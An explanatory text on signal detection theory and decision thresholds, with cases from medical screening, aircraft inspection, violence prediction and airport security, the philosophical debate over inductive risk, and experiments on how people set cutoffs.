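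Even a second test did not solve the problem in low-risk groups. Swets and colleagues describe a company screening its employees, of whom 0.3 percent are infected. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more expensive confirmatory test had only a 13 percent probability of being infected, so about six of every seven such employees were uninfected. Two positive results had a likelihood ratio of about 50, which is strong evidence, but the prior odds against infection were 332 to 1.

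Later in 2000, *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan) reported that better confirmatory tests had made false diagnoses rare. New drugs were also prolonging patients' lives, so infected people gained much more from a diagnosis than before. That increases M and lowers β*. The paper concluded that doctors should be much readier to test and that almost every adult should be tested. A cutoff that was right when there was little treatment would have been too strict a few years later, even with the same test and prevalence.

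### Cracks in aircraft wings

Technicians look for cracks in aircraft with ultrasound or eddy currents, which are small electric currents that a crack disturbs. Missing a crack may kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a sound aircraft out of service. But cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft. If one wing in 10,000 had a crack and a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rarity of cracks and the harm of missing one would cancel out, and the optimal threshold, β*, would be about 1.

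In the 1970s, in a study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 250 technicians inspect them. Swets and colleagues plotted each technician's hit rate against their false-alarm rate. The points covered nearly the whole usable part of the graph, with false-alarm rates from zero to almost 100 percent. Technicians ranged from passing nearly every specimen to rejecting nearly every one, and the Air Force had no control over where each technician fell in that range.

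The technicians also differed in sensitivity. The average area under the ROC curve was about 0.95 at the best bases and 0.55 at the worst, where inspection was barely better than guessing. Technicians at the same base performed similarly, so training or local practice probably mattered more than individual talent. The study recorded only a yes or no for each specimen, which gave one point on each technician's ROC curve. Confidence ratings would have given several points from the same inspections.

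Swets and colleagues found no sign that the industry had responded by setting thresholds deliberately. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had used the same formula for more than 25 years.

### What makes the rule usable in medicine

Doctors see the same diseases again and again, so they can count hits and false alarms and estimate the likelihood ratio directly. They can usually measure the prevalence too. They also have a reference standard, a more reliable way to find out who had the disease, such as examining tissue after surgery or an autopsy.

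In one mammography study, Swets and colleagues gave general radiologists a checklist of features to rate and a formula that turned the ratings into a probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the radiologists' hit rate rose from 67 to 80 percent. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67 percent and cut the false-alarm rate to 8 percent. Among 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32 percent have cancer, the first option would find 42 more cancers and the second would avoid 82 false alarms. The first is better if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

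Reference standards have errors of their own. A pathologist may examine a different spot from the one the radiologist saw, or find something that was not there when the radiologist took the image. Healthy patients seldom have surgery, so researchers often confirm that they are healthy by waiting several years to see whether symptoms appear.

A small share of such errors can greatly lower the measured hit rate when the disease is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a test catches 90 percent of them and flags 5 percent of the healthy. If the reference standard mislabels 2 percent of healthy patients as diseased, it adds 19 people to the diseased group, almost all of whom the test correctly clears. The measured hit rate is then 67 percent, even though the test still catches 90 percent of the patients who have the disease.

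Other mistakes make a test look better than it is. If researchers let the result of a scan influence their verdict on whether the patient had cancer, they are partly comparing the scan with itself. If they study only patients who had surgery, they will tend to include advanced cancers, which are easier to see.

The mix of cases matters even when the reference standard is perfect. Metz and colleagues describe two hypothetical methods of imaging liver cancer, one better at finding diffuse disease and the other at finding single nodules. The methods could look equally good in a mixed group of patients, but a hospital whose patients mostly have one kind of cancer would be wrong to treat them as interchangeable.

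### Predicting violence

From the 1960s onwards, psychiatrists and psychologists were increasingly asked under American law to judge whether a patient was dangerous to others. They were not good at this without aids. In the best study Swets and colleagues could find, clinicians did modestly better than chance for male patients and no better than chance for female patients.

Researchers built formulas that combine several facts about a person into a risk score. To develop the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, they followed more than 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada for about seven years after discharge. They coded about 50 facts from each man's file and kept the 12 that best predicted a new charge for a violent offense or a return to the hospital for a similar act. Of the 209 men with high scores, 115 committed a new violent offense, compared with 76 of the 409 men with low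 scores.

The area under the ROC curve was 0.76, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.0 if the scores are normal with equal spreads. In a later instrument, the Iterative Classification Tree, the questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. Its area was 0.82, or a d′ of 1.3, for more than 900 men and women discharged from three American psychiatric hospitals. Over 20 weeks, 4 percent of its low-risk group and 44 percent of its high-risk group were violent.

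These results are well above chance but still include many errors. In the Canadian study, a high score had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and a low score about 0.5. Detaining only the high scorers would have been the best policy if a miss was between 0.8 and 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thought a miss was ten times as bad would have had to detain all 618 men, although 427 of them committed no recorded violent offense.

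Swets and colleagues ask how many safe people a hospital should hold to avoid releasing one who turns out to be violent, and say that no court has ever answered with a number. The answer would determine p*. A court that accepted up to four safe people for each violent one would be setting p* at 20 percent, just above the 19 percent rate of violence among the Canadian low scorers. Judges avoid doing this openly, though every decision to hold or release someone implies some range for p*. (Whether scientists should make such value judgments is a separate dispute.)

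The instruments work this well partly because they are used on groups in which violence is common. Nearly a third of the Canadian patients reoffended. In the earlier example, where only 1 percent of systems were dangerous, a test with a d′ of 1 caught 14 percent of the dangerous ones.

A formula may also fail on people unlike those used to develop it. The Canadian patients were men, mostly white, charged with serious crimes. Swets and colleagues report that some risk factors predict violence in diverse groups, but that attempts to use certain other instruments on new groups had failed.

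A clinician sometimes knows something important that the formula leaves out. In the standard example, a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies tomorrow, but the professor has just broken a leg. A patient's threat against a named person might be similar. Such threats are too rare to appear in the formula, so there are no counts for estimating their likelihood ratio. Ignoring the threat discards evidence, but a clinician who adjusts scores whenever a case feels unusual may be less accurate than the formula alone. Researchers still disagree about which mistake is more likely.

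Acting on a prediction can also prevent us from testing it. If a patient is kept in the hospital, nobody learns whether he would have attacked someone outside it. If clinicians kept the patients who worried them most, we can learn little about such patients from follow-up studies of those released.

Milder interventions distort the records too. Suppose the hospital had closely supervised the Canadian high scorers after discharge and prevented half of their offenses. Someone who later calculated the likelihood ratio of a high score from the records would get about 1.4 instead of 2.7. The instrument would look nearly useless because the hospital had used it to prevent offenses. Researchers could avoid this by comparing supervised and unsupervised people with the same score, but some high scorers would have to go unsupervised.

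### Screening luggage and passengers

Attacks on aircraft are far rarer than violence among discharged patients. Swets and colleagues describe a plastic-explosives detector that would catch 95 percent of bombs and flag 5 percent of harmless bags. By one estimate, it would raise 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found, which implies that about one bag in 95 million contains a bomb.

Whether this is absurd depends on what the staff do after an alarm. Under the rule, they should act if a miss is more than 5 million times as bad as a false alarm. If acting means searching the bag, at a cost of $10 in time and delay, the net cost of a miss must exceed $50 million, as the loss of a full airliner probably would. If acting means clearing the terminal, at a cost of $100,000, the net cost of a miss must exceed $500 billion. The detector might therefore be worth using to choose which bags to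 search, but not to decide when to evacuate.

False alarms can also make later alarms less useful. Cockpit systems warn pilots of nearby aircraft, wind shear and other dangers, and most of their warnings are false. Officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. If it isn't, each false alarm reduces the benefit of the next hit, so the benefit used in the formula to set the threshold itself depends on the threshold. Yet buyers of these systems commonly specified a high hit rate and no limit on false alarms.

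Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, applied the rule to passengers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gives passengers a risk score and sends some of those with low risk through a quicker check. Here acting means giving someone the standard check, and a miss is a riskier passenger who gets the quick one. (Scurich and colleagues call a low-risk passenger a "positive", so they call this error a false positive.)

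They had no data to estimate the score's d′, but for comparison they list published values for other tests, most of them between about 1 and 2. If d′ were 1 and the TSA allowed only 1 percent of riskier passengers to use the quick check, about 90 percent of low-risk passengers would still need the standard one. If d′ were 2, more than 60 percent would.

For most of their calculations, they assume that half of the passengers are low-risk and that both errors are equally bad. These assumptions simplify the arithmetic, but neither comes from airport data. Elsewhere they describe the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity as optimal, which is correct only when β* is 1. An airport could need a very different cutoff if 90 percent of its passengers were low-risk, or if a miss were much worse than a false alarm.

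The TSA partly randomizes its screening instead of using a fixed cutoff. A better score raises a passenger's chance of the quick check but doesn't guarantee it, so that an attacker can't count on getting through by looking harmless. Scurich and colleagues calculate that a moderate amount of randomness would nearly double the expected loss at a d′ of 2, from 0.16 to 0.30. At a d′ of 1, the middle range of their randomized policies would raise the loss by 10 to 30 percent.

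The proofs of the threshold rule show that randomizing can never reduce the expected loss if the share of dangerous cases and the distribution of their scores are fixed. Both may depend on the policy, however, because a would-be attacker can stay at home or recruit someone with a better score. The TSA's approach could be right if it deters enough attacks to make up for the extra errors. Scurich and colleagues calculate the loss from those errors but do not estimate the deterrence.

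## Who sets the costs: the argument from inductive risk

No test result can show how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the medical examples, the cost ratio came from physicians' opinions, estimates of lost earnings or educated guesses. Philosophers of science have argued since around 1950 about whether scientists should make this judgment themselves. The main argument that they must is called the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

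### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form ("qua" means "in the role of"):

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
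4. Therefore scientists, as part of their job, make value judgments.

We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level of certainty was high enough.

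Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment when they decide that the evidence is sufficient, which is a step within science itself. He thought it a weaker argument to point out, as other philosophers had, that values influence which problems scientists study, because one can reply that choosing a problem happens before the science starts. In the terms of the threshold rule, anyone who declares a drug safe enough to sell has chosen a value of p*, the probability of harm above which they would withhold it, and p* depends only on the cost ratio. Rudner did not claim that scientists make this choice consciously, but he thought they should, because a judgment they don't notice making is outside scientific control.

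### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people act on those probabilities.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants it for children and a veterinarian wants it for pet monkeys. Suppose tests leave a 0.5 percent chance of contamination. If using a contaminated batch on children is 1,000 times as bad as discarding a good one, p* is about 0.1 percent and the physician should discard it. If using it on monkeys is only 50 times as bad, p* is about 2 percent and the veterinarian should use it. A scientist who has to declare the batch simply safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Applying the stricter standard to everyone doesn't help, because the veterinarian would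 then throw away vaccine worth using. A scientific law has so many possible uses that it makes no sense to ask how bad it would be to accept it by mistake.

Rudner had anticipated this view. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. The threshold rule partly supports him, because a scientist who is unsure of the probability can report the mean, as Page recommends, without accepting any one figure. But calculating the mean requires the scientist to say how plausible each figure is. Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that this difficulty might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view looks nothing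 like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

A scientist can leave more to the user than Jeffrey proposed by reporting a likelihood ratio and letting each user supply the prior as well as the costs.

### Accepting without acting

Isaac Levi kept the first premise and disputed the third. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, reports Levi's central objection that someone can accept a hypothesis without any practical objective. Levi, in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), returned to the opposing view, that accepting a hypothesis just means acting on it in pursuit of some objective. He agreed that scientists need a minimum probability for acceptance, but thought the standards of scientific inference could set it. According to Kaivanto and Steel, the values he allowed were scientific ones, such as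 simplicity and explanatory scope.

On this view there are two thresholds, one for belief and one for action. Suppose a scientist accepts any hypothesis that is at least 95 percent probable, and the evidence makes it 95 percent probable that a drug is safe. If selling a harmful drug is 20 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the drug should be withheld when the probability of harm is above p* = 4.8 percent. Here it is 5 percent, so the scientist should accept that the drug is safe and still keep it off the market. Audi defends this combination. A scientist might oppose general use of the drug until there are more tests, yet take it in a life-or-death emergency.

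However, a fixed minimum probability also has problems. Audi gives the example of a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. Someone who accepts everything that is at least 99.9 percent probable must accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while knowing that one of them will win. Even if Levi is right about belief, a regulator still needs a cost ratio to decide what to do. On Levi's view, the scientist does not have to provide that ratio, as long as nobody treats "scientists accept that this drug is safe" as advice to take the drug.

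### Judgments made before the result

People often do treat it as advice. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, and that their authority makes those consequences larger. Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk", had considered only the risk of accepting a finished hypothesis. Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, because scientists can also be wrong when they choose a method, classify data or pick the assumptions for interpreting it.

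Her best example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, to see whether they caused cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumors each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed with one another and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulations after their count.

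Such decisions can change a study's result. Suppose, hypothetically, that 8 of 50 exposed rats have clear tumors and another 6 have borderline growths, while 3 of 50 unexposed rats have clear tumors and none has a borderline growth. If the pathologists don't count the borderline growths as tumors, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 10 percent of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. If they count them, that probability falls to 0.3 percent, and the difference is significant. A pathologist who worries more about public health than about the cost of regulation therefore has a reason to count them.

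Not telling the pathologists which rats received dioxins would solve the problem if borderline growths were equally common in every group. In the Dow study, most borderline growths were on slides from the two higher-dose groups, which the pathologists could recognize because those doses also caused visible liver damage.

This is a better reply to Jeffrey than Rudner's. By the time a regulator receives a probability or a likelihood ratio, someone has already decided what to count as evidence, possibly with costs in mind. If the regulator then applies their own cost ratio, concern about misses can influence the decision twice.

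### Hedging the claims

Betz (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013) replied that scientists can show their uncertainty instead of resolving it. They can report the results under both ways of counting tumors, at several significance levels, or in the form "if we accept these error rates, we find that...". Elected decision-makers can then choose how cautious to be. Betz thinks this matters for democracy, since otherwise a handful of experts would set collective goals.

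Douglas had anticipated this reply in a 2009 book, arguing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong and that treating it as accurate enough is again a value judgment. Betz answered that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. As a last resort, they can say that they don't know. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which matches six levels of understanding to six kinds of statement. Under this guidance, authors who understand a process poorly should say only that, and only those who understand it well should give a probability distribution.

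A very weak claim may not help anyone decide. If β* is 4.95, a report that the likelihood ratio is between 6 and 10 is enough to make the decision, but a report that it is between 2 and 10 is not. Scientists also have to fit their findings into some reporting format. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC must "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), argues that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. Suppose a form has one label for probabilities above two thirds and another for lower ones. An expert who thinks the probability is between 60 and 70 percent has to choose a label, and might reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

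The five main positions divide the work as follows:

| Position | What scientists provide | Who sets the cost ratio for action |
|---|---|---|
| Rudner | A verdict | Scientists |
| Jeffrey | A posterior probability | Each user, for each decision |
| Levi | A verdict on what to believe, by scientific standards | Whoever has to act |
| Betz | Claims weak enough to be practically certain | Legitimate decision-makers |
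| Douglas | Findings that already reflect the costs of error at each uncertain step | Partly scientists, since others never see some of the choices |

Jeffrey's division fits the threshold rule most naturally, because one can calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing the costs. Betz's advice to report results under several assumptions answers only part of Douglas's objection, since nobody can report every combination of the small judgments in a study.

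### How far the threshold should move

None of these positions determines how far a given change in values should move a threshold. Kaivanto and Steel complain that philosophers would conclude that a standard of evidence should be "very high" without asking how high. They assume Rudner's conclusion is right and use signal detection theory to quantify it.

In one of their examples, 10 percent of patients have a disease, the net cost of a false alarm is 1.78 and the net cost of a miss is 8. This gives a β* of 2. With a d′ of 1, doctors should treat 42 percent of the sick patients and 12 percent of the healthy ones. If people came to think a miss was twice as bad as they had before, β* would fall to 1, and doctors should treat 69 percent of the sick and 31 percent of the healthy.

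The threshold depends on the base rate as well as the costs. With the original costs but only 1 percent of patients affected, β* would be 22, and doctors should treat only about 0.02 percent of healthy patients. Kaivanto and Steel found that philosophers writing about inductive risk had almost entirely ignored base rates. Rudner had made a related mistake in a footnote, writing that someone using the 5 percent significance level would be wrong one time in twenty. The error rate is one in twenty only when there is no effect to find. If one tested effect in ten is real and the test detects 64 percent of those, 41 percent of its positive findings are wrong.

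Kaivanto and Steel overstate the difference when they call base rates a much more powerful lever than costs, because doubling the prior odds against a condition has exactly the same effect on β* as doubling the cost ratio. But they are right that when a condition is extremely rare, a moderate change in costs hardly alters the error rates, because nearly every result is already on one side of the cutoff.

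They also address whether scientists should consider only the harm from mistakes, which Douglas emphasized, or also the benefits of being right. The rule uses net costs, so it has to include both, but this doesn't settle the ethical question. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit can still give the harm a larger number.

### Inferring values from a threshold

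One can also run the calculation backwards, from a threshold to the values that would justify it. Kaivanto and Steel do this for the convention of allowing a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Under the normal model with equal spreads, that rate puts the cutoff at 1.645. If d′ is 2, the likelihood ratio there is

LR = exp(2 × 1.645 − 2²/2) = e^1.29 ≈ 3.63

The cutoff is therefore optimal only if

prior odds against × cost ratio = 3.63

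Many pairs of numbers have this product:

| Prior probability that the condition is present | Prior odds against | Cost ratio that justifies the 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3.63 (a false alarm is 3.6 times as bad as a miss) |
| 22% | 3.63 | 1 (both are equally bad) |
| 10% | 9 | 0.40 (a miss is 2.5 times as bad) |
| 1% | 99 | 0.037 (a miss is 27 times as bad) |

The same 5 percent could thus come from someone who mainly fears false alarms or mainly fears misses. To tell which cost ratio would justify it, a person needs to know both the prior and d′. For a very weak test with a d′ of 0.2, the product is 1.36, and at a prior of 1 percent a miss would have to be 73 times as bad as a false alarm.

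Some philosophers have argued that a 5 percent false-alarm rate is too strict when misses are much worse than false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel point out that this doesn't follow without a base rate. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and d′ is 2, 5 percent is not too strict whenever false hypotheses outnumber true ones by at least 36 to 1. If instead false hypotheses outnumber true ones by six to one and a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, β* is 12. With d′ still at 2, the false-alarm rate should then be about 1.2 percent.

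If the priors for two groups are known, comparing their thresholds can reveal the costs they imply. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. At that rate, a doctor who uses the same likelihood-ratio threshold for both groups is acting as if missing a case in a prisoner were about one seventeenth as bad as missing one in the general population.

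The words "as if" matter because Kaivanto and Steel describe this as a reconstruction. It identifies values that would justify a threshold, whether or not anyone held them. Douglas notes that researchers usually take their significance level from their field's tradition or from a statistical package. The doctor may never have thought about prisoners. That would be a poor defense of the threshold, but it would mean the doctor had not deliberately decided that prisoners matter less.

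### "No significant risk found"

Suppose an AI evaluator uses a test with a d′ of 2, sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and reports "no significant risk found" for every system below the cutoff. The test misses 36 percent of dangerous systems. If 10 percent of systems are dangerous, the cutoff is optimal for someone who thinks a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The report alone doesn't show whether the evaluator believes that, thinks danger is rarer, or copied the 5 percent from a statistics textbook.

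Suppose a regulator agrees that 10 percent of systems are dangerous but thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The regulator's β* is 0.45, so its best cutoff is 0.60, well below the evaluator's 1.645. Systems that score between the two cutoffs get a clean report even though the regulator should withhold them. If the regulator sees only the report, a clean one has a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.95, or 0.38. This is below 0.45, so the regulator releases every system with a clean report and withholds the rest, for an expected loss of 0.77 per system. If it saw the scores, its expected loss would be 0.41.

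The evaluator can avoid this by publishing the score along with the hit and false-alarm rates at several cutoffs. A company deciding whether to let its own staff use the system could then apply a different cost ratio from a regulator deciding whether to let the public use it. If graders had trouble classifying some of the system's answers, the evaluator should also report the score twice, once counting those answers as harmful and once counting them as harmless.

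## How people set their cutoffs

People who set a cutoff by judgment usually move it toward the optimal value, but not far enough, a pattern called conservative cutoff placement. Busemeyer and Myung (1992) call this a robust finding in *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making*, citing Green and Swets's 1966 book. A reviewer can therefore know the priors, how bad each kind of error is, and how good the test is, and still apply the wrong threshold.

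Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, describe the shortfall with a factor, α. On the centered scale, where the neutral cutoff is 0 and the best cutoff is k_opt = (ln β*)/d′, the person's actual cutoff is

k = α × k_opt

Someone with an α of 1 uses the best cutoff, and someone with an α of 0 uses the neutral point. Conservative cutoff placement means an α between 0 and 1. A cutoff at k corresponds to a likelihood ratio of exp(d′k), so the person's effective threshold is β* raised to the power α.

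Suppose that 10 percent of systems are dangerous and a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm, so β* is 0.1. If α is 0.5, the reviewer acts only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. Results with a ratio between 0.1 and 0.32 should lead to action but don't. If d′ is 2, this reviewer misses 5.8 percent of dangerous systems instead of 1.6 percent, and the expected loss is 27 percent higher.

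If β* is above 1, the reviewer's cutoff is too low instead of too high. With a β* of 4.95 and the same α, the reviewer acts on any ratio above 2.2, and so stops some systems on evidence that is too weak.

### Priors and payoffs

In 1966, Ulehla asked people to recognize tilted lines. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) reports that these observers leaned towards the cutoff that minimized errors instead of the one that maximized their payoff. In earlier detection experiments by Green and by Swets and his colleagues, people had likewise drifted towards giving the two answers about equally often.

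Healy and Kubovy showed in 1981 that the shortfall occurs even when people can see the evidence clearly. They gave people numbers that stood for heights and asked whether each belonged to a man or a woman. The numbers were easy to read, so the only uncertainty came from the overlap between the two groups, whose means were one standard deviation apart. Healy and Kubovy changed the base rates, the payoffs or both. People's cutoffs fell between the neutral point and the optimum every time. They were closer to the optimum when the base rates changed than when the payoffs changed, even when the optimal cutoff was the same.

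Most later studies agree that people respond less to payoffs than to priors. To allow for this, Locke and colleagues give each its own factor. In the notation used here,

k = [α_p × ln(prior odds) + α_v × ln(cost ratio)] / d′

where α_p is the factor for priors and α_v the factor for payoffs.

Locke and colleagues' own experiment is a partial exception. Ten people, three of whom wrote the paper, judged whether a faint striped patch tilted left or right. The experimenters adjusted the tilt for each person so that d′ was about 1. Everyone did seven sessions of 700 trials, with feedback after each answer. The share of right tilts varied between sessions (25, 50 or 75 percent), as did the reward for a correct answer (2, 3 or 4 points). Eight of the ten moved their cutoffs too little in response to both priors and payoffs. Of those eight, five fell significantly further short for payoffs than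 for priors and one did the reverse, but the average difference across all ten was not significant. Locke and colleagues also list a 1978 study by Healy and Kubovy among the few exceptions.

Having two factors matters most when the priors and the payoffs favor different responses. In two of the sessions, one tilt was three times as common but the other paid twice as much, so the best cutoff favored the common tilt by only 3 to 2. Three of the ten people favored it by more than that. A single α below 1 cannot move the cutoff past the optimum, but two factors can. With an α_p of 0.8 and an α_v of 0.4, for example, a person would favor the common tilt by about 1.8 to 1.

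The two-factor formula still didn't fit everyone. For four people, making both priors and payoffs unequal did not shift the cutoff by the sum of the shifts each caused alone.

### Mistakes that cost little

Winterfeldt and Edwards thought that people stop short of the best cutoff because moving closer to it gains them little. The expected loss barely changes near the optimum, as the earlier table of cutoffs showed. They calculated that when both errors are equally bad, setting the cutoff one standard deviation from the best one reduces expected winnings by about 10 percent or less. Raising the stakes makes the loss larger in dollars but not as a percentage.

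The same is true when payoffs are unequal. Suppose that d′ is 1, the two states are equally common, and one correct answer pays three times as much as the other. Someone who stays at the neutral cutoff earns 89 percent of the maximum. Moving halfway to the optimal cutoff raises that to 98 percent, and moving the rest of the way adds only 2 percentage points.

A flat payoff curve alone would lead people to miss the optimal cutoff in both directions. To explain why their cutoffs fall short of it, we also have to assume that people start near the neutral point and stop adjusting once they notice no further gain. Winterfeldt and Edwards admitted that they could not cite a series of experiments showing the effect, because few researchers had designed ones that could isolate it.

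Researchers at the University of Texas later tested the idea by changing d′. Eight people sorted dots by their position on a screen, with a d′ of either 1 or 2.16. The curve of expected reward is steeper near its peak when d′ is higher, so people should set cutoffs closer to the optimum. They did, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best cutoff is also closer to neutral when d′ is higher. When β* is 3, the best cutoff is 1.10 from neutral at a d′ of 1 and 0.51 at a d′ of 2.16, so someone with the same α in both conditions would also end up closer to the optimum in the second.

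A more informative test compares two statistical models. In the first, each person keeps the same likelihood-ratio threshold at every d′, as a constant α implies. In the second, each person stops moving the cutoff when the reward curve flattens to a certain slope. The second model fitted better for six of the eight people.

The flatness of the curve cannot explain why payoffs have less effect than priors. The Texas researchers chose their payoffs so that a 3 to 1 base rate and a 3 to 1 payoff produced exactly the same curve, and people still did better with the base rate. Winterfeldt and Edwards had suggested that flatness might explain the difference, because changing the prior can also change the curve's shape.

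### Wanting to be right

Another explanation, which Locke and colleagues trace to the psychologists Maddox and Bohil, is that people care about accuracy as well as reward. If only the base rates are unequal, the same cutoff maximizes both. If the payoffs are unequal, the cutoff that maximizes reward produces more wrong answers. At a d′ of 1 with 3 to 1 payoffs, maximizing reward lowers accuracy from 69 to 61 percent. People who dislike this will settle on a cutoff between the most accurate one and the most rewarding one.

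If this is right, people should improve when the feedback stops making wrong answers look like failures, but only when payoffs are unequal. The Texas group tested both predictions with a simulated medical task. After each diagnosis, the usual feedback compared the person's points with what a perfect answer would have earned. The alternative feedback compared them with what an ideal decision-maker, who is also often wrong, would have earned. Someone whose sensible diagnosis turned out to be wrong could see that the ideal decision-maker had made the same mistake.

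The alternative feedback moved the cutoff closer to the optimum in 75 percent of comparisons when payoffs were unequal, but in only 48 percent, about the chance rate, when base rates were unequal. The researchers estimated that the feedback reduced the weight people put on accuracy from 0.60 to 0.35, where 1 means caring only about accuracy.

The experiment also counts against the idea that people match probabilities, saying "diseased" about as often as disease occurs. At a d′ of 1 and a base rate of 3 to 1, matching would produce a threshold of 1.59 instead of the optimal 3, which looks like typical conservative cutoff placement. But if the alternative feedback had stopped people from matching, it should have helped with base rates as well. However, the analysis used only five people, and matching fitted one of them better.

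People also fall short when only the base rates are unequal, even though the same cutoff then maximizes both accuracy and reward. Something besides a wish to be right, such as a flat reward curve, must therefore contribute to the shortfall.

### Distorted odds and overconfidence

People might also be choosing the cutoff that would be best for distorted probabilities and rewards. In ordinary gambles, many people treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and many value a doubled prize at less than double. Ackermann and Landy tested this explanation in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (2015). They measured each person's distortions in a separate set of gambles and calculated the best cutoff given those distortions. People's actual cutoffs were not close to it. A better predictor was how steeply the person's subjective gain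 rose as the cutoff moved away from the neutral point. The distortions therefore seem to affect cutoffs mainly by changing how worthwhile it feels to move away from neutral.

Kubovy suggested in 1977 that people overestimate how good their evidence is. Someone who thinks d′ is 2 when it is 1 will then move the cutoff half as far as they should. In that case α is the true d′ divided by the believed d′. Locke and colleagues point out that this can't explain why the same person's cutoff falls further short of the optimum for payoffs than for priors, unless changing the payoffs also changes how good people think their evidence is. They conclude that there are probably several causes.

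The explanations suggest different remedies. A reviewer who overestimates how well the test distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones needs better information about d′. One who hates making wrong decisions may already have that information and still refuse to withhold a system that is probably safe.

### Learning from results

Busemeyer and Myung tested whether people can find the right cutoff by trial and error. They had 36 students play doctors who sorted patients into two groups, A and B, by a test score. The average scores were 15 and −15, with a standard deviation of about 20. The students chose a cutoff instead of judging each patient, and a computer applied it and reported the results. This let the experimenters see how the cutoff changed from round to round.

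Wrongly putting a patient in group A had four times the net cost of the opposite error, so the best cutoff was about 18. Almost any positive cutoff did nearly as well, so Busemeyer and Myung counted how often students set their cutoffs above zero. Each student played 150 rounds with each of two payoff tables. The tables listed different gains and losses but had identical net costs, so the threshold rule gives the same best cutoff for both.

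The students did not treat the two tables as the same. When each round had only one patient, their cutoffs were above zero in 63 percent of the last 100 rounds with one table and in 39 percent with the other. Random choice would give 50 percent. In the second table, the largest prize was for correctly putting a patient in group A, which may have tempted students to lower the cutoff. With 15 patients per round, the figures were 87 and 94 percent.

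Busemeyer and Myung explain this as hill climbing: a student keeps moving the cutoff in the same direction while results improve and reverses when they get worse. The round-by-round records support this. In rounds where the two kinds of error had been equally frequent, students who had just lowered their cutoff raised it in 74 percent of their next moves if they had then earned less, and in 54 percent if they had earned more. An older theory, in which people correct the cutoff after each error in proportion to its net cost, predicts no difference between the two payoff tables.

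Hill climbing works badly with one patient at a time because each result is mostly luck. A student can improve the cutoff, meet an unusual patient, lose 400 points and undo the improvement. Grouping the cases helped even when the total number was the same. Students who saw three patients per round were above zero more often in rounds 11 to 50 than students who saw one per round were in rounds 51 to 150.

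Summaries don't always help. In the Texas medical task, people who got only a total after every five diagnoses set worse cutoffs than people who got a result after each one. That may be because they were judging patients one by one and couldn't tell from a total which judgments had been wrong.

### Setting an alarm

Many people set thresholds for machines, such as a nurse who adjusts a heart monitor or a factory worker who adjusts the alarm that flags faulty products. These machines can display the consequences of each setting before anyone commits to one.

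In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues gave 72 engineering students a simulated factory alarm. Either 15 or 85 percent of products were faulty, and one kind of error lost the students 120 points while the other lost them 50. The students knew these numbers and could change the alarm's threshold after every ten products.

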